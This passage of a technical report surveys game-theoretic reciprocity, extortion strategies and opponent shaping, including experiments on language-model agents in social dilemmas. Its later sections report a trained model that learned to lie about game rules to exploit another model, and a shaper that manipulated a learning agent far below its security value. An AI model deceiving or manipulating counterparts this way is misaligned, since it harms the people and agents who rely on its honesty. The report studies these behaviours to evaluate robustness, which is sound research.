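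In a public goods game with five players, each can contribute 1 point per round to a pot, which is tripled and shared equally. If everyone contributes, each player gains 2 points per round. If one player stops contributing, that player gains 2.4 and the others gain 1.4. If one of the others then retaliates by withholding its own point, the free-rider's gain drops to 1.8, but the gain of the three players still contributing drops to 0.8 each. The retaliation therefore takes 0.6 points from the free-rider and a total of 1.8 from players who never withheld.

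Retaliation also looks like a new defection to anyone who sees only their own rewards, and even players who see every move may retaliate in turn. In Ueda's many-player version of tit-for-tat, an agent contributes only if all the others contributed in the previous round. If one of five such agents fails to contribute by mistake, the other four withhold in the next round. After that nobody contributes, and a single mistaken contribution cannot restart cooperation. With two tit-for-tat players, the same mistake would lead them to take turns contributing.

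Ueda's rule still protects the agent's own payoff. The agent can guarantee itself 0 by never paying, and under the rule its total is never more than 0.4 below that. After the first round, it pays only when all the others have just paid, which has earned it at least 2 points.

Deterrence gets harder as groups grow. With five players and contributions tripled, a free-rider gains 0.4 points per round by withholding and loses 0.6 for each player who retaliates, so one retaliator is enough. With ten players and the same tripling, the free-rider gains 0.7 and loses only 0.3 per retaliator, so at least three players must retaliate. Everyone who is still contributing also loses 0.3 points per retaliator.

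Punishment that singles out the offender would avoid this. *Escaping the Tragedy of the Commons through Targeted Punishment* (2015) models a group whose punishers divide their efforts among the players they consider at fault. With six punishers, a single player at fault takes all six penalties, but three players at fault each take the equivalent of two. A group can therefore deter more with the same resources by narrowing its definition of fault. But its members have to know who did what, and they need a penalty that falls on one player, like the beam in Gathering, rather than on the whole group, like withholding a contribution to a shared pot.

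### Cooperation in a circle

Sometimes an agent can help one player but get help only from another. Suppose A can give only to B, B only to C, and C only to A. If each gift takes 2 points from the giver and adds 3 to the receiver's score, all three gain 1 point per round when everyone gives. Tit-for-tat between pairs fails here even if nobody misbehaves. A gives to B once, gets nothing back from B, and stops, although B could not repay A directly.

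*Towards Circular and Asymmetric Cooperation in a Multi-player Graph-based Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Le Gléau, Marjou and colleagues, 2022) represents such situations as a network whose arrows show who can help whom and by how much. Players can cooperate to any degree from 0 to 1. In each round, the paper's graph-based tit-for-tat agent compares what each other player received with what that player gave, and adjusts how much it is willing to give that player. It makes the same comparison for itself to decide how much to give in total. Then it looks for the largest flow of help that leaves it and returns, directly or through others, and gives accordingly.

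This partly solves the attribution problem, because the agents can see everyone's cooperation levels from the previous round. If B stops giving to C, A sees that B took without giving and cuts its help to B. But C has lost B's help, so it also gives less, and all of its gifts go to A. A therefore suffers for B's defection even though every agent can see that B defected.

Le Gléau and colleagues evaluate the method by simulation, using five social metrics. Their way of adjusting cooperation can be checked by hand in the two-player case. If $a$ is the agent's degree of cooperation and $b$ the partner's, then

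$$a_t = w\,a_{t-1} + (1-w)\big(r + (1-r)\,b_{t-1}\big),$$

where $w$ smooths the response and $r$ is a bonus that encourages cooperation. In the simplest version $r$ is fixed. Against a constant defector, the agent's cooperation then climbs to $r$ and stays there, so its losses never stop. Take $w$ = 0.5 and $r$ = 0.3 in the running example, with payoffs for partial cooperation interpolated between the usual four and the agent starting from no cooperation, as in the simulations. It finishes 100 rounds with about 17.7 points, when constant defection would have secured 25.

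A second version, which Le Gléau and colleagues designed for greater safety, lowers $r$ whenever the partner cooperates less than the agent. If $r$ falls by half of that difference each round, the agent's total loss to a constant defector levels off at about 0.23, and the agent finishes with 24.77, slightly more than tit-for-tat. A third version occasionally restores the bonus at random, so that agents stuck in mutual defection can try cooperating again. If the bonus is restored in 5% of rounds, the agent loses roughly another 1.2 points per 100 rounds against a constant defector, and this loss grows without limit.

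The safety metric in the grid-world tests mentioned in connection with amTFT is also a score from simulated play, so it covers only the opponents in those simulations.

### Imitating how nice others are

Eccles and colleagues trained groups of five in which one agent, the innovator, learned purely from its own rewards. The other four, the imitators, received their own rewards too, but also a penalty equal to

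$$(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}})^2,$$

where $N$ measures how nice each has recently been. In one version the researchers wrote the measure by hand for each game, for example by counting how often an agent cleaned the river. In the other, the niceness network described earlier supplied it. An action's weight in the total shrinks by 5% per step, so an act of greed counts for about half as much after 14 steps. That is how the imitators forgive.

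In Cleanup, a river-cleaning game like CleanUp-Lite, both versions collected far more than groups of selfish agents. In a typical game, the innovator periodically went to clean and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. The average time at which selfish groups picked an apple was a tenth of the way through the game, compared with halfway for perfectly even picking. Groups with imitators also overharvested at first, but then learned to pick more slowly.

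The innovator had learned to be considerate because its partners copied its behaviour. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of a trained innovator together and let them keep learning, the copies soon went back to neglecting the river. Agents trained only to imitate the innovator's individual actions did no better than selfish ones.

Carrying out the threat hurts the whole group, because if the innovator neglects the river, the imitators do too, and everyone gets fewer apples, including imitators who had been cleaning. The question of whom to blame does not arise in the experiments, because each group has only one innovator, and every imitator matches it. With two innovators, one diligent and one lazy, an imitator would need another rule to decide which to match.

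Eccles and colleagues offer no theorem about safety and don't measure it separately. Their innovators are selfish learners that train alongside the imitators, so they have every reason to adapt. An adversary in Harvest would not care whether the apples ran out. It could strip one patch, and imitators that matched its behaviour would help it destroy the rest of the orchard, where they could have gone on eating. The penalty for niceness pushes imitators to do this however little they have left, because the formula contains no minimum payoff. The learned version is also limited to the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the network's training. Eccles and colleagues found the network's estimates uninformative for actions the innovator rarely took, which may well include an adversary's most damaging moves.

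## Extortion: losing the fair share without falling below the floor

A self-interested opponent rarely needs to push an agent below its security value. It can keep most of the gain from cooperation for itself and leave the agent just enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can do this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma while remembering only the last round.

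### Tying two scores together

Take the payoffs of Axelrod's tournaments, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which give a security value of 1 and a fair share of 3. One of Press and Dyson's extorters cooperates with these probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Extorter's chance of cooperating now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
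| Both defected | 0 |

All four numbers come from one formula. Let $x$ and $y$ be the extorter's and the opponent's payoffs in a round, let $c$ be 1 if the extorter cooperated in that round and 0 if it defected, and let $p$ be its chance of cooperating in the next. Then

$$p - c = \tfrac{1}{26}\big[(x-1) - 3(y-1)\big].$$

After mutual cooperation, for instance, both payoffs are 3, so the right side is −4/26 and $p$ is 11/13. Now add up the formula over a whole match. On average, $c$ in each round equals $p$ from the round before, so the left side cancels except for its first and last terms, much as in the proof that nobody can get far ahead of tit-for-tat. The expected total of the brackets therefore never gets further than 26 from zero, however long the match. The long-run averages $s_X$ and $s_Y$ must then satisfy

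$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1).$$

So the extorter's gain over the security value is three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does. This multiple is called the extortion factor. Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory doesn't help the opponent escape this. They call such rules zero-determinant strategies because their proof sets a determinant to zero. The shorter argument here follows *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012).

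The same method enforces other linear relations, as long as all four probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Tit-for-tat is the case with an extortion factor of 1, which makes the two players' averages equal. Another family of strategies fixes the opponent's average at any chosen value from P to R. No zero-determinant strategy lets a player fix its own average. No strategy can guarantee a player its fair share, because an opponent who always defects holds the player's average to at most P. A player can at most make unfairness unprofitable for the opponent, which is the approach the algorithm LAFF takes.

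Because the extorter's average rises and falls with the opponent's, the opponent does best by always cooperating. The extorter then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages about 3.73, while the opponent averages about 1.91. The opponent's average is almost twice its security value but more than a third below its fair share. In the running example, the same extortion factor gives the extorter 0.85 per round and its opponent 0.45. As the factor grows, the opponent has less incentive to cooperate, because the extorter's best score approaches 4.33 while the opponent's approaches 1, which it could get by defecting.

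An extorter of this kind can't hold its opponent below the security value in the long run, even if the opponent plays badly. The two payoffs in any round add up to at least 2, so the long-run gains can't both be negative, and under the formula they can't have opposite signs. This also makes the extorter safe and unbeatable in the long run. The argument requires T + S ≥ 2P, the same condition as tit-for-tat's bound. Press and Dyson found that when T + S is below 2P, a learner that starts from constant defection has no immediate incentive to become more cooperative, so an extorter would struggle to get it to start cooperating.

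### Giving in, and refusing

The next table gives expected totals over 100 rounds, calculated from the definitions. The extorter has a factor of 3 and cooperates in the first round.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Extorter's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 193 | 371 |
| Tit-for-tat | 115.5 | 120.5 |
| A copy of the extorter | 113 | 113 |
| Always defects | 108 | 98 |

Against tit-for-tat, the two players' long-run averages must be equal and the extorter's gain must be three times tit-for-tat's, so both gains must be zero. The extorter defects now and then, tit-for-tat retaliates, and after about nine rounds on average the two settle into permanent mutual defection. As usual, tit-for-tat is barely outscored, but it finishes with well under half of the 300 points that mutual cooperation would have brought, and 78 fewer than an opponent that gave in to the extorter would have earned.

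So the agent that gets extorted is the one that adapts. Press and Dyson simulated an extorter with a factor of 5 against an opponent that adjusted its strategy in small steps to raise its own score. They tried many adjustment rules, and under every one the learner ended up at the extorter's preferred outcome, scoring 1.59 to the extorter's 3.94. They had not proved that this always happens. The learner is working as designed, since each step raises its score.

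An opponent that understands what the extorter is doing can refuse, accepting a lower score for a while in the hope of better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the extorter may change its strategy, since otherwise refusing just lowers both players' scores.

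People don't seem to refuse extortion for long. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), human subjects played against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. The subjects cooperated with the extortionate programs as often as with the generous ones, and did so more as the games went on. The extortionate programs scored significantly higher than the generous ones, and half of them beat the score for mutual cooperation. They never became more generous, so the subjects gained nothing by refusing to cooperate.

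### Populations, partners and rivals

Extortion does much worse when extorters play each other. Two extorters hold each other's gains to zero, as the table shows, so extorters gain less as they spread and have fewer others to exploit. Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations whose members tended to copy whoever was scoring well. Extortion did well only in very small groups, up to about ten members with their settings, where being ahead of a neighbour matters more than scoring well. In larger populations, extorters could help break up groups of defectors, but more cooperative strategies such as win-stay-lose-shift then replaced them.

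When the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it, extorters never meet their own kind. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, the hosts learned to extort when the microbes adapted faster, and the hosts took more than 90% of the gains. When both adapted at the same speed, neither could extort the other. The slower side wins because the faster side adjusts to it. This matters for machine learning too, where one agent may be frozen while another is still learning.

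Stewart and Plotkin's *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studies generous zero-determinant strategies, which measure both scores against R, rather than P as in extortion, and take the larger share of any loss. Both players get R if the opponent always cooperates, and less than R otherwise. Stewart and Plotkin proved that, under weak selection, such a strategy can resist replacement by any other as long as its loss is at most about twice the opponent's. In simulations where populations could move among all one-round rules, populations spent over 100 times longer near these strategies than expected by chance, except when the population was very small.

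A strategy can do well in a population without being safe. Suppose a generous player in the running example always loses exactly twice as much as its opponent, relative to the mutual-cooperation payoff of 0.75. Against a constant defector, it averages about 0.18 per round, below its security value of 0.25, and its total shortfall grows for as long as the match lasts. The defector averages 0.46, when it could have earned 0.75 by cooperating. The generous player is therefore protected only if the defector cares about earning the higher payoff.

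Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015) named the two aims in *Partners or rivals?*. A partner strategy lets both players share the best joint outcome fairly, but a co-player who tries for more than that ends up with less. A player using a rival (or competitive) strategy never gets less than its co-player. In this report's terms, partners have the incentive property and rivals are unbeatable in the long run. Extorters are rivals, and the generous strategies of Stewart and Plotkin are partners. In *Study examines how 'partner and rival' strategies can foster or destroy cooperation* (2018), Martin Nowak concedes that a partner must sometimes let the other player get more, but says that the other player still gets less by exploiting the partner than it would from full cooperation.

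This incentive can hold even when the opponent has a longer memory than the partner. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, define partners as strategies that never defect first and that sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. They identify the partners among strategies that respond to the opponent's last $n$ moves, and the equilibrium survives even if the opponent remembers more. CAPRI, the three-round rule from Murase and Baek, is both a partner and a rival. CAPRI and an extorter would get almost nothing out of each other, so refusing an unfair share wouldn't get CAPRI a fair one.

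### Extortion as a route to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents learned to cooperate because they could extort each other. So even if adapting makes an agent extortable, a designer might hesitate to build agents that don't adapt.

The agents play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Each agent is a small neural network that receives the whole history of the current game as input. Its weights stay fixed during a game, but its behaviour can change as the history grows. This is in-context learning, which also lets a language model pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

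In half of its training games an agent meets another learning agent, and in the other half it meets a "tabular" opponent, which has a random probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. The agent is not told which kind it is facing. Weis and colleagues trained some agents with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and others with their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI). A PPI agent learns to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves. To choose a move, it simulates the next 15 rounds and shifts its predicted behaviour towards whatever earns more. It then retrains on the games it has played this way.

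Both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with other learners. Partway through training, they tried to extort their counterpart at the start of each game, which led to more cooperation later on. When they recognised a tabular opponent that didn't play like tit-for-tat, they defected on it heavily. They learned to cooperate only when they trained with the mixture and had to work out who they were playing. Agents trained only with other learners ended up defecting on each other. So did agents trained with the mixture when Weis and colleagues told each one its tabular opponent's probabilities, or that it was facing another learner.

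To explain this, Weis and colleagues split the training into two stages. They first trained a PPI agent only against tabular opponents, and it learned to recognise its opponent and move to a best response within a single game. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by playing so that its best response was to cooperate on unfair terms. The frozen agent adapts within each game and the new one changes only between games, so the agent that adapts more slowly again extorts the faster one.

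The new PPI agent earned about 0.9 per round, slightly less than the 1 from mutual cooperation but far more than the 0 from mutual defection. When Weis and colleagues repeated the experiment with A2C, the exploiter earned about 1.25, which leaves its opponent at most 0.5 under these payoffs. They suspect that the exploiter had found a complicated trick against that particular network. The guarantee that an extorted opponent stays above its security value comes from Press and Dyson's formula, so it may not hold against a trained exploiter, which needn't follow that formula.

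Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other. Extorters that follow Press and Dyson's fixed rules end up defecting against each other, but these two could still adapt. Within a game, each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, and training then reinforced the change, so both moved towards full cooperation. The PPI results are averages over ten training runs. With A2C, the agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into defection.

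On this evidence, extortability can help or hurt an agent, depending on the opponent. It gives two extortable learners a reason to leave mutual defection, but an extortable agent facing a frozen extorter settles for the smaller share. Designers can also get cooperation in other ways. In Coins, a selfish learner learned to cooperate with amTFT, which doesn't learn during play and so can't be trained to give in to extortion. I am therefore reluctant to treat the result as a reason to leave deployed agents extortable, especially as it comes from one small matrix game.

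### Learning tit-for-tat

An agent can also keep learning without seeking a best response to whatever the other player does. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) introduces learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), in which an agent learns towards a cooperative goal and checks whether its counterpart is learning towards the same goal.

Clifton and Riché treat the people or companies who deploy the agents as players in a learning game. The agents themselves choose moves in a base game, such as Coins. In the learning game, each deployer chooses a learning algorithm, a rule that turns the history so far into a policy, and receives the long-run average reward its agent earns. A learning equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no deployer could do better by submitting a different algorithm. There are usually many such equilibria, and to pick one, the deployers need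 to agree on a welfare function, which scores joint outcomes. Clifton and Riché use the sum of both players' rewards.

An L-TFT agent trains two policies during play. The cooperative policy learns to raise the sum of rewards, and the punishing policy learns to lower the counterpart's reward. This punishment is harsher than amTFT's selfish play, and in Chicken it could leave the agent with less than its own security value.

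The agent also keeps two models of its counterpart. The first assumes that the counterpart is learning to maximise the sum of rewards with the same kind of algorithm, and the only unknown is how much it explores. The second can fit any behaviour. After each 20-step episode, the agent compares how well the two models explain the counterpart's moves. If the first model does worse by more than a margin set by $q$, the agent punishes the counterpart for the next episode. A higher $q$ makes the test more lenient.

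Clifton and Riché tested L-TFT agents in Coins and in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 to a lone defector and −3 to the other player. They also built an exploiter that simulates the agent's test and acts selfishly whenever the simulation predicts it will go unpunished. In both games, L-TFT agents learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and, eventually, with an exploiter that knew their setting. The agents punished a selfish learner that ignored the test, but received low payoffs themselves.

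Learning takes time, and the exploiter profits in the meantime. The table shows average payoffs per step over the first 4,000 steps of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the L-TFT agent's payoff listed first.

| L-TFT agent | With another L-TFT agent, same setting | With an exploiter that expects the lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient test (q = 0.95) | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |
| Strict test (q = 0.55) | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |

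Steady cooperation yields −1 per step. With the lenient test, the exploiter got slightly more than this and the agent got 0.41 less. The strict test detected the exploiter and punished it heavily, but two strict agents did worse with each other than two lenient ones, presumably because of false alarms. amTFT's threshold involves the same trade-off. When Clifton and Riché treated the choice of settings as a game, the equilibrium was a mixture in which the L-TFT side averaged −1.23 and the other side −1.08, both well above the security value of −2. By the end of longer runs, every combination of settings had reached mutual cooperation.

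These are test results, and no theorem limits what an L-TFT agent can lose to an untested opponent. The method also requires the agent to see the full state of the game and both players' actions and rewards, though not the counterpart's policy. Clifton and Riché call the assumption that agents know each other's reward functions perhaps their most restrictive, since a deployer could gain by misrepresenting what it wants. Their agents can also announce when they are punishing, so that the counterpart doesn't mistake punishment for a new defection.

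The agent must also know roughly how a cooperative counterpart would learn. A well-meaning partner that uses a different algorithm or welfare function could fail the test. Even small differences could matter in Coins, where a player can often reach a coin by several equally short paths. If the agent's model rated one path slightly higher, a partner that took another might look like a defector. To prevent this, Clifton and Riché made the model treat nearly equal moves as equal.

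## Opponent shaping and language-model agents that learn tit-for-tat

amTFT and CCC use a hand-written reciprocal rule, whereas opponent shaping aims to produce reciprocity through training. An agent that accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other agent learns has a reason to reward cooperation and punish defection. Researchers have recently tried opponent shaping on language models, and some of the resulting agents play something like tit-for-tat.

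### LOLA and its picture of the opponent

An ordinary learner improves its policy as if the opponent's policy were fixed. LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, plans for the opponent as it will be after its next learning step. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two policies, a LOLA agent tries to raise

$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\big).$$

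The second argument is the opponent's policy after a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the opponent's payoff fastest. That direction depends on $\theta_1$, so the agent can calculate how changing its behaviour would change what the opponent learns.

The running example shows why this leads to reciprocity. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability $c$ in every round, and the agent cooperates with probability $p$ after the opponent has cooperated and $q$ after it has defected. Each extra cooperative move costs the opponent 0.25, but it also changes how often the agent cooperates, which is worth 0.75 a time. As $c$ increases, the opponent's average payoff therefore changes at the rate

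$$0.75\,(p - q) - 0.25.$$

An ordinary learner ignores the effect of $p$ and $q$ on the opponent's next learning step, and lowers both until it always defects. A LOLA agent takes that effect into account. Starting from $p = q$ and $c = 0.5$, it gains by raising $p$ if $\eta$ is above 0.2, and by lowering $q$ for any $\eta$. A high $p$ and a low $q$ amount to tit-for-tat, and LOLA agents trained in self-play did learn tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

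*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists LOLA's weaknesses: the agent has to know the opponent's learning rule, it considers only its immediate effect on the opponent's learning, and it relies on second derivatives that are noisy to estimate.

If the opponent doesn't learn, it never takes the learning step that LOLA anticipates. Against an opponent that cooperates at random half the time, tit-for-tat averages 0.5 in the running example, while constant defection would average 0.625. The agent misses the best response but stays above its security value. An opponent that looks further ahead can shape a LOLA agent, because the LOLA agent is also a learner. M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping, 2022) makes no assumption about the opponent's learning rule. It plays through many of the opponent's updates and learns by trial and error what scores well over the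 whole sequence. According to Garcia Segura and colleagues, it outperformed LOLA-based agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Advantage Alignment

LOLA is also too expensive for language models, because its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Advantage Alignment, which Juan Agustin Duque and colleagues published in 2025, gets a similar effect by changing one quantity in ordinary reinforcement learning. That quantity is the advantage, which measures how much better an action turns out for a player than its policy does on average. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Advantage Alignment replaces player 1's advantage at step $t$ with

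$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k.$$

The first term is the usual one. The second, weighted by $\beta$, multiplies the opponent's advantage by a discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages. This sum is positive if things have recently gone well for the agent and negative if they have gone badly. Training favours actions that help the opponent in the first case and actions that hurt the opponent in the second.

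Suppose the opponent defected in the previous round and the agent's advantage was −1. Defecting now would give the opponent an advantage of −2. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the second term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−2) × (−0.9) = 0.81, so training reinforces the retaliation. If the agent's advantage in the previous round had been +1 instead, the term would be −0.81 for the same defection.

The derivation assumes that the opponent is more likely to choose actions with a higher expected payoff for itself. This describes an exploiter reasonably well, but not an adversary. The method also needs the other players' advantages, and therefore their rewards, during training, although the finished agent doesn't.

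Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give the formula for more than two players. The formula sums the second term over all the other players, multiplying each one's advantage by the same sum of the agent's own past advantages. The attribution problem recurs here because that sum of past advantages doesn't record who caused a loss. After one player hurts the agent, the second term therefore favours actions that hurt all the other players. In a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk, agents trained this way still ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners, but total wealth measures cooperation, not safety.

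### Language models that learn to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, first tested what ordinary training does to language models in social dilemmas. They had open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each play ten-round games against itself. They trained the models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which runs a group of games from the same starting conditions and compares each result with the average of the others.

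One of the games was a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of Axelrod's tournaments. Its moves were labelled A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and each can see what the items are worth to the other.

Trust-and-Split adds conversation to a game about dividing 10 coins. Each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends a message and then proposes how many coins to keep. If the proposals add up to more than 10, the game divides the coins in proportion to the proposals. When the player who values the coins more always takes them all, each player averages 50 points a round. When both always demand all 10, each gets five coins and averages 27.5 points.

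Agents from every model family ended up playing greedily in every game. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with Advantage Alignment added to GRPO. In half of the games, the model played an earlier version of itself instead of the latest one, which added some variety to its opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned to cooperate with itself and with unconditional cooperators. Against a constant defector, it lost the first round and then defected. The next table gives average points per round in the other two games, with the first-named player's score first.

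| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy agent, greedy agent | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator, greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment, unconditional cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Against greedy agents, the reciprocating model loses far less than an unconditional cooperator. Unlike tit-for-tat, it also exploits unconditional cooperators to some extent. Instructing the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

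The results varied between training runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended with agents that always demanded everything. These agents are hard to exploit simply because they never concede anything, and they pull both averages towards 27.5. If they scored 27.5 in every pairing, the other six averaged about 46 with themselves and 25.8 against greedy agents, so the successful runs would have been more cooperative, and slightly less secure, than the averages in the table. Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on a different model, Olmo 3 7B, and all three runs broke down into malformed output.

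### Training a new opponent against the finished agent

To go beyond ready-made opponents, Piche and colleagues also froze a model and trained a new opponent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Piche and colleagues first tested models with no special training in these games. GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, lost ground steadily in Trust-and-Split once its opponent had trained for about 50 steps. The opponent had learned to lie about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The same kind of trick also worked on GPT-5 nano, a small closed model, in a single run. Piche and colleagues call both models advanced, but neither was among the leading closed models, and both ran with low reasoning effort. The result shows that a much smaller model can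 learn to exploit a larger one that doesn't check what its partner tells it, but it doesn't show how the strongest models would have done.

When the frozen model was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new opponent found no such trick and learned to cooperate instead, as the selfish learner did in Coins when Lerer and Peysakhovich retrained it against amTFT. This is much better evidence than a score against a fixed set of opponents, because the new learner could search for weaknesses in this agent.

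But the new learner was an exploiter, rewarded for its own points, and nobody trained an adversary to minimise the agent's points. A learner that changes its policy in small steps can also miss a profitable strategy that requires several changes at once, especially when its moves include free-form messages. The test therefore supports the incentive property in Trust-and-Split but doesn't prove it, and it provides little evidence about play against an adversary.

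Piche and colleagues acknowledge that they tested robustness by experiment and offer no worst-case guarantee, which they consider hard to define when one player's gain need not be another's loss. The security value is one good definition, and it is easy to calculate in their games. A player who always demands all 10 coins gets at least five, and an opponent who does the same limits any player to five, so the security value in Trust-and-Split is 27.5 per round. By the same argument, it is 82.5 in Split No-Comm. Against greedy agents, the Advantage Alignment agents fell short of these values by an average of 1.3 and 0.5 points per round, respectively. These losses are small, but no theorem bounds them against other opponents or in longer games.

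### Shaping a learner below its security value

Garcia Segura and colleagues used opponent shaping for the opposite purpose, with a method they call ShapeLLM, to find out how much a language-model agent could take from another that was still learning. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and each move was a single token. The ordinary learner saw the rules and the last round, and updated its policy after every 20-round game. The other agent, the shaper, updated its policy only after five such games, and throughout them it also saw a running count of all past outcomes. It could therefore learn how its play in one game affected the learner's behaviour in the next.

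The table shows average points per round after training. The security value is the learner's.

| Game | Security value | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | 0 | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1 | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, bonus for the shaper | 1 | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

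The first game has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Over 20 rounds the learner collected about 2 points, although constant defection would have secured 20. Press and Dyson's extortion strategies can't push an opponent that low, and would earn the extorter at most about 3.67 points per round in this game.

The exploitation developed in three phases. In the first, both agents cooperated a good deal until the shaper cut its cooperation sharply. In the second, the shaper cooperated at a steady level, which was enough to keep the learner cooperating. In the third, the shaper slowly reduced its cooperation until it hardly ever cooperated, but the learner continued to cooperate. This was probably because the learner had almost stopped trying defection by then, so it had little experience from which to learn that defecting gave higher rewards.

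In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Random play would guarantee the learner an average payoff of 0, but the shaper won almost every round. In Chicken, where each driver loses 5 in a crash, the shaper went straight and the learner swerved, so the learner got its security value. When two ordinary learners played each other, one also ended up swerving, but which one varied between runs.

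Shaping benefited both players in the Stag Hunt, where ordinary learners mostly ended up hunting hares. In the last game, mutual cooperation gave the shaper 6 points instead of 3, and the shaper taught the learner to cooperate even though the learner's payoffs still favoured defection in any single round.

The results in the first three games held when Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the learner's initial tendencies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner scored between 0.01 and 0.07 whether it initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper's extra information doesn't explain this, because an ordinary learner that saw a count of the outcomes so far in the current game still ended up in mutual defection.

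The exploited agent was not a reciprocator, so the experiment doesn't show that tit-for-tat fails. By the bound derived earlier, no opponent could have left tit-for-tat more than 1 point below its security total in this Prisoner's Dilemma. The exploited agent was vulnerable because it kept learning from an opponent that had planned for its learning, and once again the agent that updated more slowly took the larger share. The Advantage Alignment agents were frozen when the new opponent trained against them. If an operator let such an agent keep learning from its interactions, it would no longer be the agent that passed the test, and neither group tested whether a shaper could exploit that learning.

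### A training objective with "safe" in its name

Another option is to penalise exploitability directly during training. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, train language models to maximise

$$J = u - \lambda_e e - \lambda_c c - \lambda_x x,$$

where $u$ is the agent's expected payoff and the $\lambda$s are weights. The penalty $e$ is for exploitability, $c$ is for collusion, meaning harmful coordination with a willing partner, and $x$ is for costs that the agent's behaviour imposes more widely, such as lost total welfare.

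Arumugam and colleagues estimate $e$ by averaging over a fixed pool of hostile strategies, which they say does not give true worst-case exploitability. "Safe" therefore does not refer to a worst-case bound here. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the pool has two strategies, one of which always defects. An agent could have zero exploitability by this measure and still lose heavily to a third strategy.

Their safety score is the whole of $J$, so a higher payoff can make up for greater exploitability. For example, in a negotiation game, the model Gemma 4's exploitability more than doubled after training, from 0.06 to 0.14, but its payoff rose from 6.04 to 10.93 and its safety score rose from −0.32 to +2.19.

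In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen 3.5-4B improved most clearly. Its exploitability fell from 5.0, the largest lead an opponent can gain in a single round, to 1.25. The paper's figures for Gemma 4 conflict, but none of them shows lower exploitability after the full training than before it. One of them, 0.625, equals the lead per round that a constant defector would have over tit-for-tat (5 points over eight rounds).

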